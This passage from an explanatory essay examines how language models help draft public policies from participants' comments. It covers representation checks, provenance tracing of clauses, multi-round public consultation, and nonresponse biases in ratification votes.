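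The 2023 project also tested the five statements on abortion with a fresh sample of 100 Americans. They rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. Five statements that GPT-4o wrote from the same comments in a single request did nearly as well, with 78 people giving those top ratings and three feeling less than well represented. The matching inflates both results, because the researchers used people's ratings to decide which statement to judge them on.

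For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as the model's list. Organisers would adopt the list unless a participant's statement revealed a group that the list had unfairly ignored. In that case, they could choose a list that is fair by the votes people actually cast, so even a badly faulty model could not leave participants worse off than a process without one. However, participants would have to vote on a great many statements.

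Lazar and Manuali would go further and keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that summarising, taken to its limit, is itself a decision procedure, because it turns many different views into one output. A final vote partly answers this objection, but voters can choose only among the texts they are given.

### Going back to the public

A guarantee limits what a chain can lose, but recovering what has already been lost requires new input. The process that Konya and colleagues tested consults the public three times. First, a group of 250 to 300 people learns about an issue and discusses it in writing. GPT-4 drafts policy clauses from points of agreement across demographic groups, the organisers choose which clauses to use, and experts revise those. A second group of the same size comments on the draft, and the organisers revise it again. A third group of 1,000 people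 votes on the result.

The final policies on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars had 75 to 81 per cent support overall and at least 70 per cent in every demographic group measured. Some clauses were quite specific. One in the medical policy, with 81 per cent support, had the AI always say that it is not a qualified professional and can make mistakes. Another, with 65 per cent support, let it give approved instructions for urgent treatment such as CPR after directing the user to emergency services. A clause like that would have settled the case in which AI judges marked answers explaining CPR as violations.

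The second group can object to a clause that gets public opinion wrong, but it can't tell which of the first group's views were left out of the draft. Because the draft starts from points of agreement, it is unlikely to include a minority's demands. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the process doesn't directly handle questions without a consensus, and that biased or ignorant organisers could do harm. The organisers found their experts through personal contacts, chose the clauses and decided how to respond to comments.

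### Tracing rules to their sources

Reviewers could find omissions more easily if every rule came with a record of its sources. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes such a record, called *clause-level provenance*. Software splits a draft into clauses and scores how similar each one is to participants' comments. It then removes the comments that seem to have produced a clause and has the model rewrite the draft. If the clause disappears, those comments probably influenced it. If it stays, it may come from other comments, or the model may have added it on its own. Removing every comment on the topic would help distinguish these two explanations.

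Participants could ask what happened to their comment and challenge a clause that misrepresents it. Each participant could make three challenges per round, with a few more for people from under-represented groups, and the software would offer alternative wordings. A random subset of participants would then review the text. After revisions, everyone would vote on whether to ratify it, with a minimum turnout required. Dana could find out that her request had become a ban on guessing and object before the rule took effect.

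The proposal has no results yet. Its planned trial would compare human facilitation, AI mediation and the full system, plus versions without the provenance display or without challenges, so researchers could see which parts help. It would involve about 750 people and cost $11,000 to $15,000. But the sample size is based on the number of people, and people who share conversations and drafts would not give independent responses, so each version would need many separate conversations.

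Beltoft and colleagues also want every provision to have a traceable source. They say the same body should draft both the majority and minority versions of a contested provision, because a minority version by a less skilled drafter could be rejected for its style alone. Keeping the losing versions would also show whether the same group is always in the minority.

Mahajan has released a tool that lets officials see which participants a summary covers poorly and revise it. This could help them find omissions, but if they keep revising until the coverage score rises, they will need a different measure to check the result.

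### What asking again costs

Every extra round requires more effort from participants, and many won't take part. On Habermolt, few users corrected their agents. People with more free time or more practice with software could make most of the challenges, so a system meant to protect overlooked participants could give the most active people a second advantage.

AI agents could save participants effort by speaking for them, but this would add another step where a model could misread their views. In a second experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people divided a budget in three ways: joining a discussion with AI agents, having an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but being represented by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion.

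Ratification also brings a second round of nonresponse. Suppose 750 of 1,000 participants like the final rules and 250 don't. If 80 per cent of the satisfied people return to vote but only half of the others do, 600 will vote for the rules and 125 against. Approval will appear to be 83 per cent instead of 75. Recruiting new participants for the vote, as Konya and colleagues did, avoids this particular problem, but only the original participants can notice that their own comments were left out. Using both groups would catch more errors but cost more.

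A high approval rate can also hide what the chain has lost, because people readily approve of well-written text. When Anthis and colleagues had agents write policies instead of budgets, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest point allowed. CoVal's short checklist matched the crowd's rankings despite leaving out many people's criteria. The 2025 paper on generative social choice tested its process on reviews of an obesity drug. Statements that GPT-4o wrote without reading any reviews scored 3.15 out of 6, against 3.39 for the full process, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so people might have judged the statements differently.

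Reviewing the text closely may not solve this. Konya and colleagues asked some voters whether they supported a policy before and after rating its clauses, and support rose every time. The researchers see this as a sign of deliberation. Support might also have risen because agreeing with a series of reasonable sentences makes people more inclined to approve of the whole.

A test that asks people to make trade-offs is harder to pass with good writing alone. In the budget experiments, Anthis and colleagues measured how much a person's preferred split overlapped with the final one. If Dana would divide 100 points among four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the policy gives each priority 25, then 20 points have moved and the similarity is 80. Organisers could ask held-out participants to divide points among the final rules, then compare the result with the priorities the document sets. This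 would show whether a rule has too much or too little weight, but to find a missing rule, organisers would need to ask an open question beforehand.
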